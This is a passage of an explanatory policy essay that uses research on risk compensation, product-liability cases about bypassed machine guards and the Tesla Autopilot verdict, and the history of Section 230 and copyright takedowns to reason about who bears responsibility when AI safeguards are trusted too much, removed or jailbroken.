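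Some later work supported the theory more than the original estimate. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset over time, but the engineering benefits of the devices appeared to "swamp" it. In an interview, Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls his own study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He still defends the basic theory, and says the continuing debate is about how large the response is in specific cases.

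### Seat belt laws, state by state

National rules on car design are hard to study because they apply everywhere at once. Mandatory seat belt laws are easier to study because American states passed them at different times, starting with New York in December 1984. By the end of 1997, every state except New Hampshire had one. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used records of belt use and road deaths in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997.

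Cohen and Einav looked separately at how much seat belt laws increased belt use and how belt use affected deaths. The second effect is hard to measure because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, which can make belts look harmful. To deal with this, they first compared each state with itself over time, then used only the changes in belt use that came from the laws. They argue that the timing of a law depended on the legislature's agenda and had little to do with recent deaths.

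To test for careless driving, they looked at pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A seat belt in somebody else's car can't protect these people, so belt use should affect them only if it changes how drivers behave. The table shows the estimated change in deaths per mile driven when belt use rises by 10% (for example, from 50% to 55%).

| Method | People in cars | People outside cars |
|---|---|---|
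| Ignoring lasting differences between states | +1.1% | +1.6% |
| Comparing each state with itself | −0.5% | −1.2% |
| Using only changes that came from the laws | −1.3% | −0.4%, not statistically different from zero |

The apparently strong evidence for Peltzman in the top row disappears once the comparison allows for some states being more dangerous than others. Some earlier researchers had taken similar results as support for Peltzman. Cohen and Einav also found no effect when they looked at pedestrians alone, or at the number of accidents in the 17 states for which they had data.

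They estimated that each additional percentage point of belt use saves 136 lives a year, and that raising use from 68% to 90% would save about 1,500 to 3,000. Belt use rose by about 22 percentage points under laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and by about 11 under laws that let them issue a fine only after stopping the car for something else.

The estimate for people outside cars is imprecise. At the upper end of its 95% margin of error, raising belt use from 68% to 90% would increase their deaths by about 5%, or roughly 270 a year, which is still far fewer than the lives saved inside cars. In one version of the analysis, however, stricter laws were associated with almost 9% more deaths outside cars. Cohen and Einav don't have an explanation for this, but they doubt that belts were the reason, because the result disappears in another version and does not match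 their findings on belt use.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. Laws with strict enforcement reduced deaths in cars by 5 to 9%, while weaker laws had a smaller effect that depended on the method. Their main estimates again show no increase in deaths outside cars, and the awkward result disappears when the extra years are included. However, when they gave populous states more weight, three of four versions of the analysis showed more deaths outside cars after a state moved from weak to strict enforcement, so a modest offset is still possible.

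The test can also miss careless driving. A driver who speeds up on an empty road mostly endangers the people in the car, which would not raise pedestrian deaths and would show up only as a smaller benefit for people in cars.

### Race cars, airbags and a virtual roof

The best evidence of a large response comes from NASCAR, the American stock car racing series. Racing suits this kind of study because the drivers are all highly skilled and the organizers postpone races in bad weather. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) found strong support for the idea that NASCAR drivers drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. The drivers crashed more often but were less likely to get hurt, according to the New Zealand Initiative's *Does society's suppression of risk actually increase risk-taking behaviour?*

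Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a rule that required racing drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint. The rule almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers even though accidents per race went up, but it also increased the risk to spectators and pit crews. Commuters may respond less to such protection, because they gain a few minutes at most by driving more aggressively, while racing drivers make a living by getting ahead of other cars.

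The evidence on ordinary drivers with airbags is weaker than it looks. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, of whom 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. Unlike statewide data, their data showed who bought the safer cars, and careful drivers were more likely than others to buy them. After allowing for this, they found that neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. They suggest that drivers used the extra safety to make faster trips.

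They did not observe anyone's speed, and their sample included only 16 accidents with a clear injury or worse. Government engineers expected early airbags to reduce the probability of injury by 20%, which would be about three accidents out of 16 if every car had an airbag, but at most a third did. A sample this small could easily miss a real benefit. Airbags also don't prevent crashes, so drivers who fully offset the benefit would have to crash more often, and the study found no significant increase in crashes.

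A roofing experiment shows the change in behavior much more directly. For *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave*, De la Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) asked participants to install shingles on a real roof with a 27-degree slope, which a virtual environment made seem 20 feet above the ground. Each participant worked under three levels of protection. With guardrails and a system to stop falls, they stepped closer to the edge, leaned over it and spent more time exposed to a fall. Risk-taking rose by as much as 55%.

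The 55% figure is the largest increase, not the average, and the roof was virtual, so nobody could actually fall. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, make a similar objection to controlled driving experiments, because people who face no physical or financial danger have no real trade-off to make. The 55% also measures behavior, not injuries. If injuries rise in proportion to risk-taking, workers are still safer overall as long as the equipment prevents more than about 35% of the injuries that would otherwise occur. A harness and guardrail that work properly should prevent far more than that.

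De la Garza and colleagues also describe cases in which one precaution led to another. At one pizza store, delivery drivers helped set a goal of stopping completely at 80% of intersections, while at another, management imposed the same goal. Both groups met it, but only the drivers who had helped set it also began to use their turn signals and seat belts more. The researchers think people compensate less when they feel that a precaution is their own choice. If so, a deployer that picks and tests its own filter may stay more careful than one that has to accept the developer's.

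### Caps that parents leave off

W. Kip Viscusi, another economist, wrote about child-resistant medicine caps in 1984. Aspirin poisonings among young American children were already falling when the caps became compulsory in the early 1970s, and he found that they fell no faster afterwards. He suggested that the caps had made parents feel safe enough to take less care, for example with where they kept the bottles.

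This finding depends on how fast poisonings would have fallen without the caps, so it has the same weakness as Peltzman's prediction of road deaths. Even if the caps did fail, the reason may not be that parents felt too safe. Winston and colleagues give leaving hard-to-open caps off the bottle as an example of offsetting behavior, but a parent might do that because the cap is a nuisance. A warning could help a parent who trusts the cap too much, but a parent who finds it a nuisance needs one that is easier for adults to open.

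A deployer may likewise check less because it trusts an AI filter, or switch the filter off because it blocks too many harmless requests. Only the first is risk compensation, but both leave the public less safe than the developer's tests suggest.

### How large is the offset?

No single figure covers all these cases, but complete offset looks like the exception. For seat belts, it is possible to work out a rough upper limit. Cohen and Einav report that about 30% of people wore belts in states without a law, and that a strictly enforced law raised this by 22 percentage points. Laboratory studies suggest that a belt prevents 40 to 50% of deaths among front-seat occupants in accidents. At 45%, and with no change in driving, such a law should reduce deaths in cars by

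(22% × 45%) ÷ (1 − 30% × 45%) ≈ 11%

Anderson and colleagues found 5 to 9%. If careless driving explained the whole difference, it would have canceled between about a fifth and a little over half of the benefit. The same reasoning gives a higher range for Cohen and Einav's estimate of lives saved. The government expected an increase in belt use from 68% to 90% to save 5,536 lives a year, while Cohen and Einav expected it to save 1,500 to 3,000, a shortfall of roughly half to three quarters.

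Careless driving probably explains only part of these gaps. Cautious people are more likely to obey a belt law, while the most reckless drivers, who cause more than their share of deaths, are more likely to ignore it. A law would therefore save fewer lives than the simple calculation predicts, even if nobody drove differently. Cohen and Einav say the government's figure differs from theirs because the government inferred belt use from drivers in fatal accidents instead of from roadside counts.

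Maheshri and Winston give more weight to behavior. They point out that researchers using crash reports or controlled tests find that belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60%, while those studying whole states find a reduction of about 10%. They argue that crash reports leave out everyone who avoided a crash, and so can't show whether belts make crashes more common. This is a good criticism of the crash studies, but much of the gap exists because those studies measure the effect on people who wear belts, while the state studies measure the effect on the whole population. As the calculation above shows, a belt that prevents 45% of deaths among the people who wear it would reduce a state's deaths by only about 11% if 22% of people started wearing one.

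For ordinary drivers, the evidence supports a net benefit from protection. Riskier driving probably offsets only part of that benefit, and the offset may be close to zero. The response can be much stronger when people have a lot to gain from taking risks, as in NASCAR. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, a later assessment by Peltzman's colleague Randall Kroszner, also concludes that seat belts saved lives but that more reckless driving offset part of the benefit.

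### Would an AI safeguard make people careless?

Risk compensation seems likely when people know about the protection, they gain by taking more risk, and someone else bears part of the loss. NASCAR meets all three conditions, while AI safeguards are a mixed case.

People who use a chatbot for ordinary work mostly notice its safeguards when it refuses a request, which may rarely happen. They are unlikely to become careless because of a protection they never think about. Drivers don't see their airbags either, but they know about them because airbags are a selling point. Deployers are in a similar position, since they can read the developer's documentation and may choose a model partly for its filters. They therefore seem more likely than casual users to take less care because of the safeguards.

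Users who have seen a model refuse dangerous requests might wrongly assume that the answers it does give have been checked in some way. Refusal training mainly targets harmful requests and does little to prevent ordinary mistakes, such as the invented citations for which courts have sanctioned lawyers.

Taking less care saves a deployer the cost of reviewers and saves a user the time spent checking answers. Some of this is efficient, because a good filter can make review a waste of money. The gain also depends on what the safeguard does. A seat belt makes risky driving less dangerous for the driver, whereas a refusal removes a risky option, more like a speed limiter. A person who is refused help building a weapon rephrases the request or looks for another model, rather than becoming careless. Filters that catch accidental errors in the output are closer to seat belts, since they reduce the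 harm from the deployer's own mistakes.

The effect of leaving losses to others is less straightforward, because a safeguard can make people careless only if they were careful to begin with. In the earlier review example, a deployer that bore only a tenth of the loss skipped review even without a safeguard, so adding one could not make it less careful. The greatest danger is probably a safeguard that protects the deployer better than it protects other people, as the head-and-neck restraint protected racing drivers but not spectators.

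A company that offers a medical chatbot might pay an employee 20 per job to review the answers. Review saves the company 15 by catching offensive language that would embarrass it and 10 by catching wrong doses. The wrong doses would do 60 of harm, but the company expects to pay for only 10 of that because most patients never sue. Review saves the company 25 in total, more than it costs, so the company pays for it. If the developer then adds a filter that blocks all offensive language, review saves the company only 10. The company drops it, and patients lose a check that was preventing 60 of harm. This happens even though the filter works perfectly and the company understands exactly what it does. The company would keep the reviewers if it had to pay for the full 60.

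Studies of cars, caps and roofs can't show how often this happens with AI. *The Mirage of Safety* (Abouzahra, 2026) suggests that people become less vigilant when they let an AI agent interpret information for them, because they treat its interpretation as a sign that things are safe. Abouzahra calls this the "AI Guard-Down Effect" and proposes testing it more directly, with experiments on sorting messages, sharing sensitive data and using AI tools at work without approval. The paper offers a theory and a research plan but no results, and it concerns trust in an AI agent's interpretations rather than trust in a developer's filters.

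A direct test of whether filters make people careless would be fairly simple. Researchers could give everyone the same AI answers with the same planted errors, tell a random half that a safety filter had screened the answers, and count how many errors each group caught. They would also need a version in which a filter really removes some errors, since people might check less and still let fewer errors through, as with the roofers and their harnesses. Charging some participants for each error they miss would show whether the prospect of paying for harm keeps people checking.

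## Who pays when a machine's guard is removed or ignored

When someone defeats a safeguard or trusts it too much and another person gets hurt, a court has to divide the blame. American courts were doing this for factory and farm machines long before anyone sold an AI model. The makers had fitted guards, and employers or owners cut holes in them, removed them or wore them out. Much of the law comes from New York, whose highest court is the Court of Appeals. The lawsuits tend to look alike because American workers injured on the job usually get workers' compensation and in return can't sue their employer. They sue the machine's maker, which tries to shift the blame back to the employer.

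### A hole in the safety gate

In 1965, Reed-Prentice sold a plastic molding machine to Plastic Jewel Parts. A gate kept workers' hands out of the mold, and an interlock let the machine run only when the gate was closed. According to Past Paper Hero's case summary, *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Div. of Package Mach. Co*, Plastic Jewel cut a 6-by-14-inch hole in the gate so it could feed a nylon cord through the machine continuously. In 1971, Gerald Robinson, a 17-year-old employee, reached through the hole while the machine was running, and the mold closed on his hand.

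In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co.*, the jury put 40% of the fault on Reed-Prentice and 60% on the employer, Plastic Jewel, according to Lewis. The Court of Appeals reversed the verdict in 1980 and held that Reed-Prentice owed nothing. Reed-Prentice's staff had seen similar machines with holes in the gates, and an expert testified that safer designs would have been inexpensive, but the court decided that neither point made the company liable. Robinson had not identified a defect in the gate itself, and the accident could not have happened if Plastic Jewel had left the gate alone. Judge Abdus-Salaam restated the reasoning in *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014): a maker must sell a safe machine, but its duty "does not extend to designing a product that is impossible to abuse".

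Courts still apply this rule. In a 2020 decision on the New York Courts website, the maker of a mixer-grinder was not liable because someone had rewired the machine to bypass its interlock.

A sound guard therefore moved all the responsibility to whoever removed or ignored it. This benefits the maker and, in principle, makes employers more careful. But it can leave an injured worker with nobody to sue, because workers' compensation protects the employer from lawsuits.

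### Guards made to come off

Six years later, the court considered a case about a forklift with a removable overhead guard. A large roll of paper had fallen on the head of the operator, Lopez, who sued the manufacturer. Manufacturers have good reasons to make such a guard removable. Cetient's *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc*, the lower appeals court's opinion, mentions forklifts that have to work under low ceilings, where a fixed guard could get in the way.

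In *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1986), the New York Court of Appeals let a jury decide whether the forklift was reasonably safe. The court distinguished the forklift from the molding machine because there was evidence that its maker had "purposefully manufactured" it to work without the guard. If so, removing the guard was a normal way to use the forklift, and the maker was responsible for how safe it was without one.

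A manufacturer can sometimes let a knowledgeable buyer decide whether to get a safety device. Under a 1999 New York case about a school bus sold without an optional back-up alarm, as summarized by the law firm Wilson Elser (2014), a product without an available safety device is not defective if the buyer thoroughly knows the product and its use, the product is reasonably safe without the device in some normal uses, and the buyer can weigh the risks of going without it. New Jersey's highest court was less willing to leave safety to buyers in a 1972 case about a punch press. It reversed the dismissal of the injured worker's claim and ordered a new trial, as Past Paper Hero's *Bexiga v. Havir Mfg. Corp* recounts.

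An AI developer that lets deployers turn down a filter is in much the same position as the forklift maker. It would have a good defense if the deployer was a security firm that tests the model thoroughly and needs answers the filter would block, and a weaker one if the deployer was a two-person startup that switched the filter off because customers complained.

### The meat grinder without a warning

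In 1993, Luis Liriano lost his right hand and lower forearm in a meat grinder at Super Associated, a grocery store where he had worked for a week. He was 17 and had recently immigrated to the United States. Hobart had sold the grinder with a guard in 1961, but the store had removed the guard. The machine had no warning against using it without the guard, as the federal judge Calabresi (1998) explained in *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation*. Hobart learned that many buyers were removing the guards and added such a warning to its grinders in 1962, a year after it sold this one.

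The trial judge dismissed the claim that the grinder's design was defective, but let the jury decide whether Hobart should have warned users. The federal appeals court wasn't sure that New York law allowed this, so it asked the state's highest court, the New York Court of Appeals. That court answered in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998) that a failure-to-warn claim can survive even when someone has altered the product. No design can rule out every later alteration, but a warning label costs little. The maker may also hear about dangerous alterations from all over the country, while each buyer knows only its own machine. New York courts had already held in 1984 that a maker's duty to warn can continue after the sale if it learns of a new danger.

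Hobart also argued that no one needs a warning about putting a hand in a meat grinder. Calabresi (1999), in *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation*, replied that a warning can also tell people about a safer option. Drivers who can see a steep hill don't need a sign about it, but they may want to know about a flatter road. A worker may know that a grinder is dangerous without knowing that it is supposed to have a guard and that he can ask for one. Liriano also didn't have to prove that a label would have saved his hand. Missing warnings tend to cause this kind of accident, so Hobart had to offer evidence that this case was different, and it offered none.

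Bowbeer and Killoran (1999), in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, attacked the decision. (Bowbeer was a lawyer at 3M, a large manufacturer.) They pointed out that Liriano could not read English, and that the grinder's label telling users to keep their fingers out had disappeared by the time of the accident. The guard had stayed riveted in place for more than 30 years until the store forced it off a few weeks before. These facts make it doubtful that another label would have helped Liriano, but they are a weaker argument against requiring labels in general, because many other workers could have read one.

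The jury assigned 5% of the liability to Hobart, 95% to the store and none to Liriano. The trial judge thought it unreasonable to find Liriano faultless, and a second jury assigned him one third. If Hobart and the store split the remaining two thirds in the same ratio as before, Hobart's share was about 3%, the store's 63% and Liriano's 33%.

Judge Newman, who agreed with the result, noted that the decision could discourage makers from fitting guards. Without a guard, the danger would have been obvious and Hobart might have escaped liability. He doubted the decision would have this effect, because makers don't want their machines to cut off hands and can avoid this liability with a cheap notice. An AI developer might similarly worry that adding a filter users can bypass could expose it to liability.

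### A warning is no substitute for a guard

A manufacturer can also be liable for leaving the guard out. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American product liability law that the American Law Institute published in 1998, treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. A warning that leaves a significant part of the risk in place does not excuse a manufacturer from adopting a safer design, because some users will not see the warning, pay attention to it or care. Courts don't have to follow the Restatement, but many do.

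Suppose an unguarded grinder would cause 1,000 of expected harm over its life. A label reduces this to 600, while a guard that costs 100 reduces it to 50. A maker that uses only the label leaves 550 of harm that the guard would have prevented for 100, and the label does not excuse this. If the guard cost 800, a label might be enough.

An AI developer's terms of service that forbid dangerous uses are more like a warning label than a guard. If a reasonable filter would have prevented most of the harm, pointing to a rule that the user broke is unlikely to be enough for the developer to avoid liability.

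A guard is also not enough if it is badly designed. In the 2014 case, a grape farmer named Peter Smith owned a post-hole digger with a plastic shield over a rotating joint. He drilled so deep that the shield kept hitting the ground, and after about four years it was so broken that he took it off. A new one would have cost $40 and taken half an hour to fit. He lent the machine to a friend, whose 16-year-old stepdaughter, Jessica Bowers, lost an arm when the joint caught her jacket.

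The Court of Appeals upheld an $8.8 million verdict that put 67% of the fault on the companies that made and sold the machine, 30% on Smith and 3% on his friend. Reed-Prentice had escaped liability because its gate was sound, but here the manufacturer knew that the shield could touch the ground and had never tested whether it would survive the contact. Abdus-Salaam wrote that owners have to maintain their machines but shouldn't have to keep replacing a defective part.

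The dissenting judge thought the jury had blamed the companies simply because they had money. Smith had ignored large warning decals, and both sides agreed that an intact shield would have prevented the accident. The judge argued that if the designer and the farmer had been equally rich, everyone would have wanted the farmer to pay. That is a reasonable worry about how juries divide fault, but two of the companies' own engineers had testified that the shield should last as long as the machine unless somebody abused it. An AI filter that blocks so many harmless requests that deployers routinely turn it off may have the same kind of defect as the plastic shield.

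### When a later wrong ends the maker's responsibility

Lawyers call the farmer's conduct an intervening cause, meaning an event between the defendant's carelessness and the injury. It releases the defendant from liability only if it was extraordinary or had little to do with the danger the defendant created. In Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting, another New York case from 1980, a contractor had put only a flimsy barrier around a hole in the street. A driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure, crashed through the barrier and hit a worker. The driver was clearly at fault, but so was the contractor, because a proper barrier is meant to stop cars that leave the road for any reason.

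A party that makes someone else's crime possible is sometimes still responsible for the harm. A landlord who leaves the front door lock broken, for example, may be liable when a burglar attacks a tenant, because the lock is meant to keep intruders out. The same argument applies to an AI developer whose filter is meant to stop misuse but is carelessly weak.

New York's rule about altered guards is an exception to this. Reed-Prentice knew that customers were cutting holes in the gate, and it still owed nothing. Abdus-Salaam explained in a footnote that foreseeability matters when someone misuses a product, as Smith did by driving the shield into the ground, but not when someone deliberately destroys a sound safety feature. In a misuse case, the maker must show that the misuse was unforeseeable.

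Other states protect makers less. Icklan (1986) reported in *The Expanding Scope of Products Liability* that New Jersey had extended makers' responsibility to some injuries that follow a substantial alteration. Rabb (2026) reported in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a Mustang that exploded, even though the car had been modified.

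### Autopilot and the dropped phone

In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

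The car still had its guards, and the two sides argued over whether it did enough to keep its driver attentive. It monitored attention mainly by detecting force from McGee's hands on the steering wheel, which doesn't show where a driver is looking. Lawyers for Angulo and Benavides's family argued that this was inadequate and that Tesla should not have let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for. Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the automatic speed control by keeping his foot on the accelerator, and argued that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much.

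In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had already settled, 67% responsible. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The first two sums are Tesla's share of about $129 million in total compensation. The punitive damages are meant to punish Tesla alone, so McGee's share of the blame did not reduce them. Tesla therefore owes about $243 million, almost twice the victims' entire loss.

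The jury also heard what Elon Musk had claimed about Autopilot. Electrek (2026) reports an argument that such claims lead drivers to pay less attention. If that's right, a company can encourage the carelessness it later blames on the user. Electrek also reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it.

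Tesla appealed, and several groups filed briefs supporting it in July 2026. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation objects to punishing Tesla when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. If the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the limit would be about $128 million.

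Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argue that the verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla* would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. This objection matters most for AI because, if the appeals court agrees, it may become harder to sue an AI developer for lacking a safeguard that its competitors also lack. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

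One jury's 33% is also a poor guide to what other juries would do. *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Tesla has usually settled fatal Autopilot cases shortly before trial, most recently one about a 2023 crash into a fire truck.

### How far the rule carries over to AI

| Case | What happened to the safeguard | Maker and seller | Employer, owner or driver | Others |
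|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molding machine | Employer cut a hole in it | 40%, then nothing on appeal | 60% | None |
| Meat grinder | Employer removed it, and there was no warning | About 3% | About 63% | Injured worker, about 33% |
| Post-hole digger | Owner wore it out and took it off | 67% | 30% | Friend who borrowed it, 3% |
| Autopilot | It failed to keep the driver attentive | 33% | 67% | None |

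In these cases, the safeguard changed how juries divided responsibility, but it never excused anyone downstream of the manufacturer. Only the maker of the molding machine paid nothing, because its guard was sound and the employer had deliberately defeated it. A developer's filter is therefore unlikely to protect deployers in court, although it may lead to the developer sharing the damages.

Sharing liability can still make a deployer less careful. In the earlier example, an employee's review cost 20 and prevented 80 of expected harm when there was no filter. A deployer that always gets sued would pay for review if its share of the liability was above 25%, so the farmer's 30% would be enough. But if a filter blocks half the harm, review prevents only 40, and the deployer would pay for it only if its share was above 50%. At 30%, it would skip a review that was still worth doing. The developer's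 70% would give it a reason to improve the filter, but that may not make up for the missing review.

It isn't clear whether a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards, counts as altering the product. The 1980 decision's phrase "consciously bypassing built-in safety features" describes a jailbreak well. But a jailbreak doesn't change the model, and its safeguards still work for the next user. If a court treats a jailbreak as misuse rather than alteration, the developer has to show that the misuse was unforeseeable, which is difficult when people publish jailbreaks online. The distinction could matter a great deal for misuse defenses like the one OpenAI has raised in the ChatGPT death suits.

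A developer would also find it hard to show that its filter was as sound as the gate on the molding machine. The intact gate made the accident impossible, while filters let some harmful requests through even when nobody tampers with them. These failures don't make every filter defective, because the law requires a reasonable design, not a perfect one. But they give an injured person much more basis for arguing that a particular filter was.

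The comparison is weakest for a model that runs on the developer's own computers. New York courts judge a machine by its condition when it leaves the maker's hands, because the maker can't follow it into every factory. The developer of a hosted model keeps control of it and can see attempts to bypass the safeguards, fix a weakness for all users at once and close an abuser's account, so there is less reason for its duty to end at the date of sale. The EU's new product liability directive takes a similar view of software that stays under the manufacturer's control. A model that anyone can download is more like the molding machine, since users can retrain their own copy to stop refusing requests. Even then, a victim could compare it to the forklift and argue that the developer knew how easily users could remove the safeguards.

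The employers and owners in these cases were easy to find, but a user who jailbreaks a model may be anonymous or have no money. If a jury puts 67% of the blame on the user and the rest on the developer, and each owes only its own share, as in the Tesla case, the victim recovers a third of the loss from the developer and probably nothing from the user.

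## Content moderation: what happened when platforms were freed from liability for trying

In the meat grinder case, Judge Newman worried that a maker could increase its liability by fitting a guard. An American online service had already increased its liability in 1995 by moderating users' posts, and Congress changed the law within a year. Courts and companies have now worked under the new rule for 30 years, and their experience is the best available record of what firms do once the law stops punishing them for imperfect safeguards.

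### The service that moderated lost

CompuServe, an early online service, carried Rumorville, a daily newsletter written by an outside company. A competitor of the newsletter sued CompuServe over defamatory statements in it. In Cubby v. CompuServe (1991), a federal judge in New York treated the service like a newsstand, which is liable for what it carries only if it knew or had reason to know about the defamation. CompuServe won because it hadn't reviewed the newsletter before publication.

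Its rival Prodigy marketed itself as a family service. It published rules for posts, used software to screen them for offensive words, and let "board leaders" delete messages. In 1994, an unidentified user accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud on a Prodigy bulletin board. The New York court in Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy (1995) held that Prodigy was a publisher because it controlled content, and so, like a newspaper, it was liable for defamation in what it published.

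Congress responded with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit explains in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that decisions like the one against Prodigy had created "a perverse incentive not to moderate any offensive content". The privacy group EPIC's *Coalition Amicus Brief CA v. Meta* (2025) calls this the "moderator's dilemma".

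Suppose a service receives 100 defamatory posts a year, each causing $1,000 of harm, and every victim who can sue does so and wins. Basic moderation costs $20,000 and catches 90 of the posts. Better moderation costs $25,000 and catches 99. The table shows what the service pays in moderation costs and damages.

| Rule | No moderation | Basic moderation | Better moderation | Cheapest for the service |
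|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only services that moderate are liable (Prodigy) | $0 | $30,000 | $26,000 | None |
| No service is liable (Section 230) | $0 | $20,000 | $25,000 | None |
| Every service is liable for what stays up | $100,000 | $30,000 | $26,000 | Better |
| Basic moderation earns full protection | $100,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 | Basic |

Section 230 looks no better than the Prodigy rule in the table because the table leaves out advertisers and users, who dislike abusive posts. If attracting them makes either level of moderation worth an extra $22,000 to the service, the service still does nothing under the Prodigy rule but adopts basic moderation under Section 230. It doesn't adopt better moderation, although spending another $5,000 would prevent $9,000 of harm.

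The third rule gives the right answer only because the table ignores lawful posts that moderators delete by mistake. A service earns very little from any one post and could lose $1,000 by keeping it, so it would delete anything that looked risky.

### Two protections, and a speaker who stays liable

Section 230 has separate rules for hosting and removal. The hosting rule bars courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The removal rule protects a service when it acts in good faith to remove material it considers objectionable. The hosting rule has no good-faith condition, so it covers a service that never moderates as fully as one that employs thousands of moderators.

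People who post get no such protection for their own words. The law leaves downstream liability intact, so a victim of defamation can sue whoever wrote it, but often can't reach that person in practice. In 1995, an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. At one point, Zeran was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He sued AOL for being too slow to remove the posts and for failing to stop new ones, and in 1997 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL even after he had complained. Nobody ever identified the poster. Zeran said that AOL hadn't kept adequate records of its users, the sort of failure that keeps a safeguard from supporting liability because victims can't find out whom to sue.

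A victim who wants to identify an anonymous speaker usually has to sue an unnamed defendant and subpoena the platform, then perhaps the speaker's internet provider. Many American courts first ask for evidence that the claim is sound. If a claim is worth $20,000, pursuing it costs $15,000 and there is a 50% chance of finding a speaker who can pay, a sensible victim will give up, because the expected recovery of $10,000 is less than the cost.

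Even people who win a lawsuit against the author of a post may be unable to get the post removed. A California lawyer won a judgment of more than $550,000 against a former client over Yelp reviews, but in 2018 the California Supreme Court decided that Section 230 prevented a court from ordering Yelp to remove them.

### What the platforms did with their freedom

Large platforms moderated content even though Section 230 didn't require them to. Barrett (2020), in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, counted about 15,000 content reviewers working for Facebook, most of them through contractors, and about 10,000 for YouTube and other Google products. Section 230 probably made some of this moderation possible. Inserra (2026), in *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230*, defends the law because it lets platforms host other people's speech and still remove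 what they and their users find objectionable.

But a company that moderates content for commercial reasons can also stop doing so. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the company cut its trust and safety staff by about 30% worldwide, according to figures Australia's online safety regulator published in 2024. Under American law, those cuts gave people harmed by posts no new claim against the company.

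The hosting rule can go badly wrong, as it did with Backpage, a classified advertising site. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred a suit against Backpage by young women who said traffickers had advertised them there while they were minors. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2017 that the site's filter deleted words such as "teenage" from sex ads before the site published them, which made the ads look safer without protecting anyone.

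### Copyright: protection with conditions

Section 230 doesn't cover copyright. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects hosting services from damages for copyright infringement only if they promptly remove infringing material once they learn of it or receive a proper notice. They must also have and apply a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts. The internet provider Cox lost this protection in 2018 because a federal appeals court found that it had not carried out its policy in any consistent or meaningful way.

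An uploader who thinks a removal was wrong can send a counter-notice. The service then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner goes to court. This returns the dispute to the owner and the uploader, but it depends on uploaders knowing their rights and daring to use them.

Services also remove a lot of material they shouldn't. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, examined a sample of more than 108 million removal requests, most of them sent to Google Search. About 4% targeted material that did not match the copyrighted work, and nearly 30% raised some question about their validity.

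YouTube does more than the law requires. Its Content ID system compares each upload with files supplied by copyright owners, who can block a matching video, track it or collect its advertising revenue. YouTube launched the system in 2007, a few months after the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion. YouTube can't have built the system only because of the lawsuit, since work had begun earlier and it also needed licenses from music and film companies. Still, a host that could lose its safe harbor had a strong reason to show that it took copying seriously.

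Content ID made about 722 million claims in the first half of 2021, according to YouTube's first copyright transparency report. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million of them, or 0.5%, and won 60% of those disputes, so at least 2.2 million claims, or 0.3%, failed. The real error rate could be much higher, since an uploader who keeps disputing a claim risks a penalty on their account. If uploaders disputed and won only one in 20 of the wrong claims, the system made about 44 million wrong claims, or 6% of the total.

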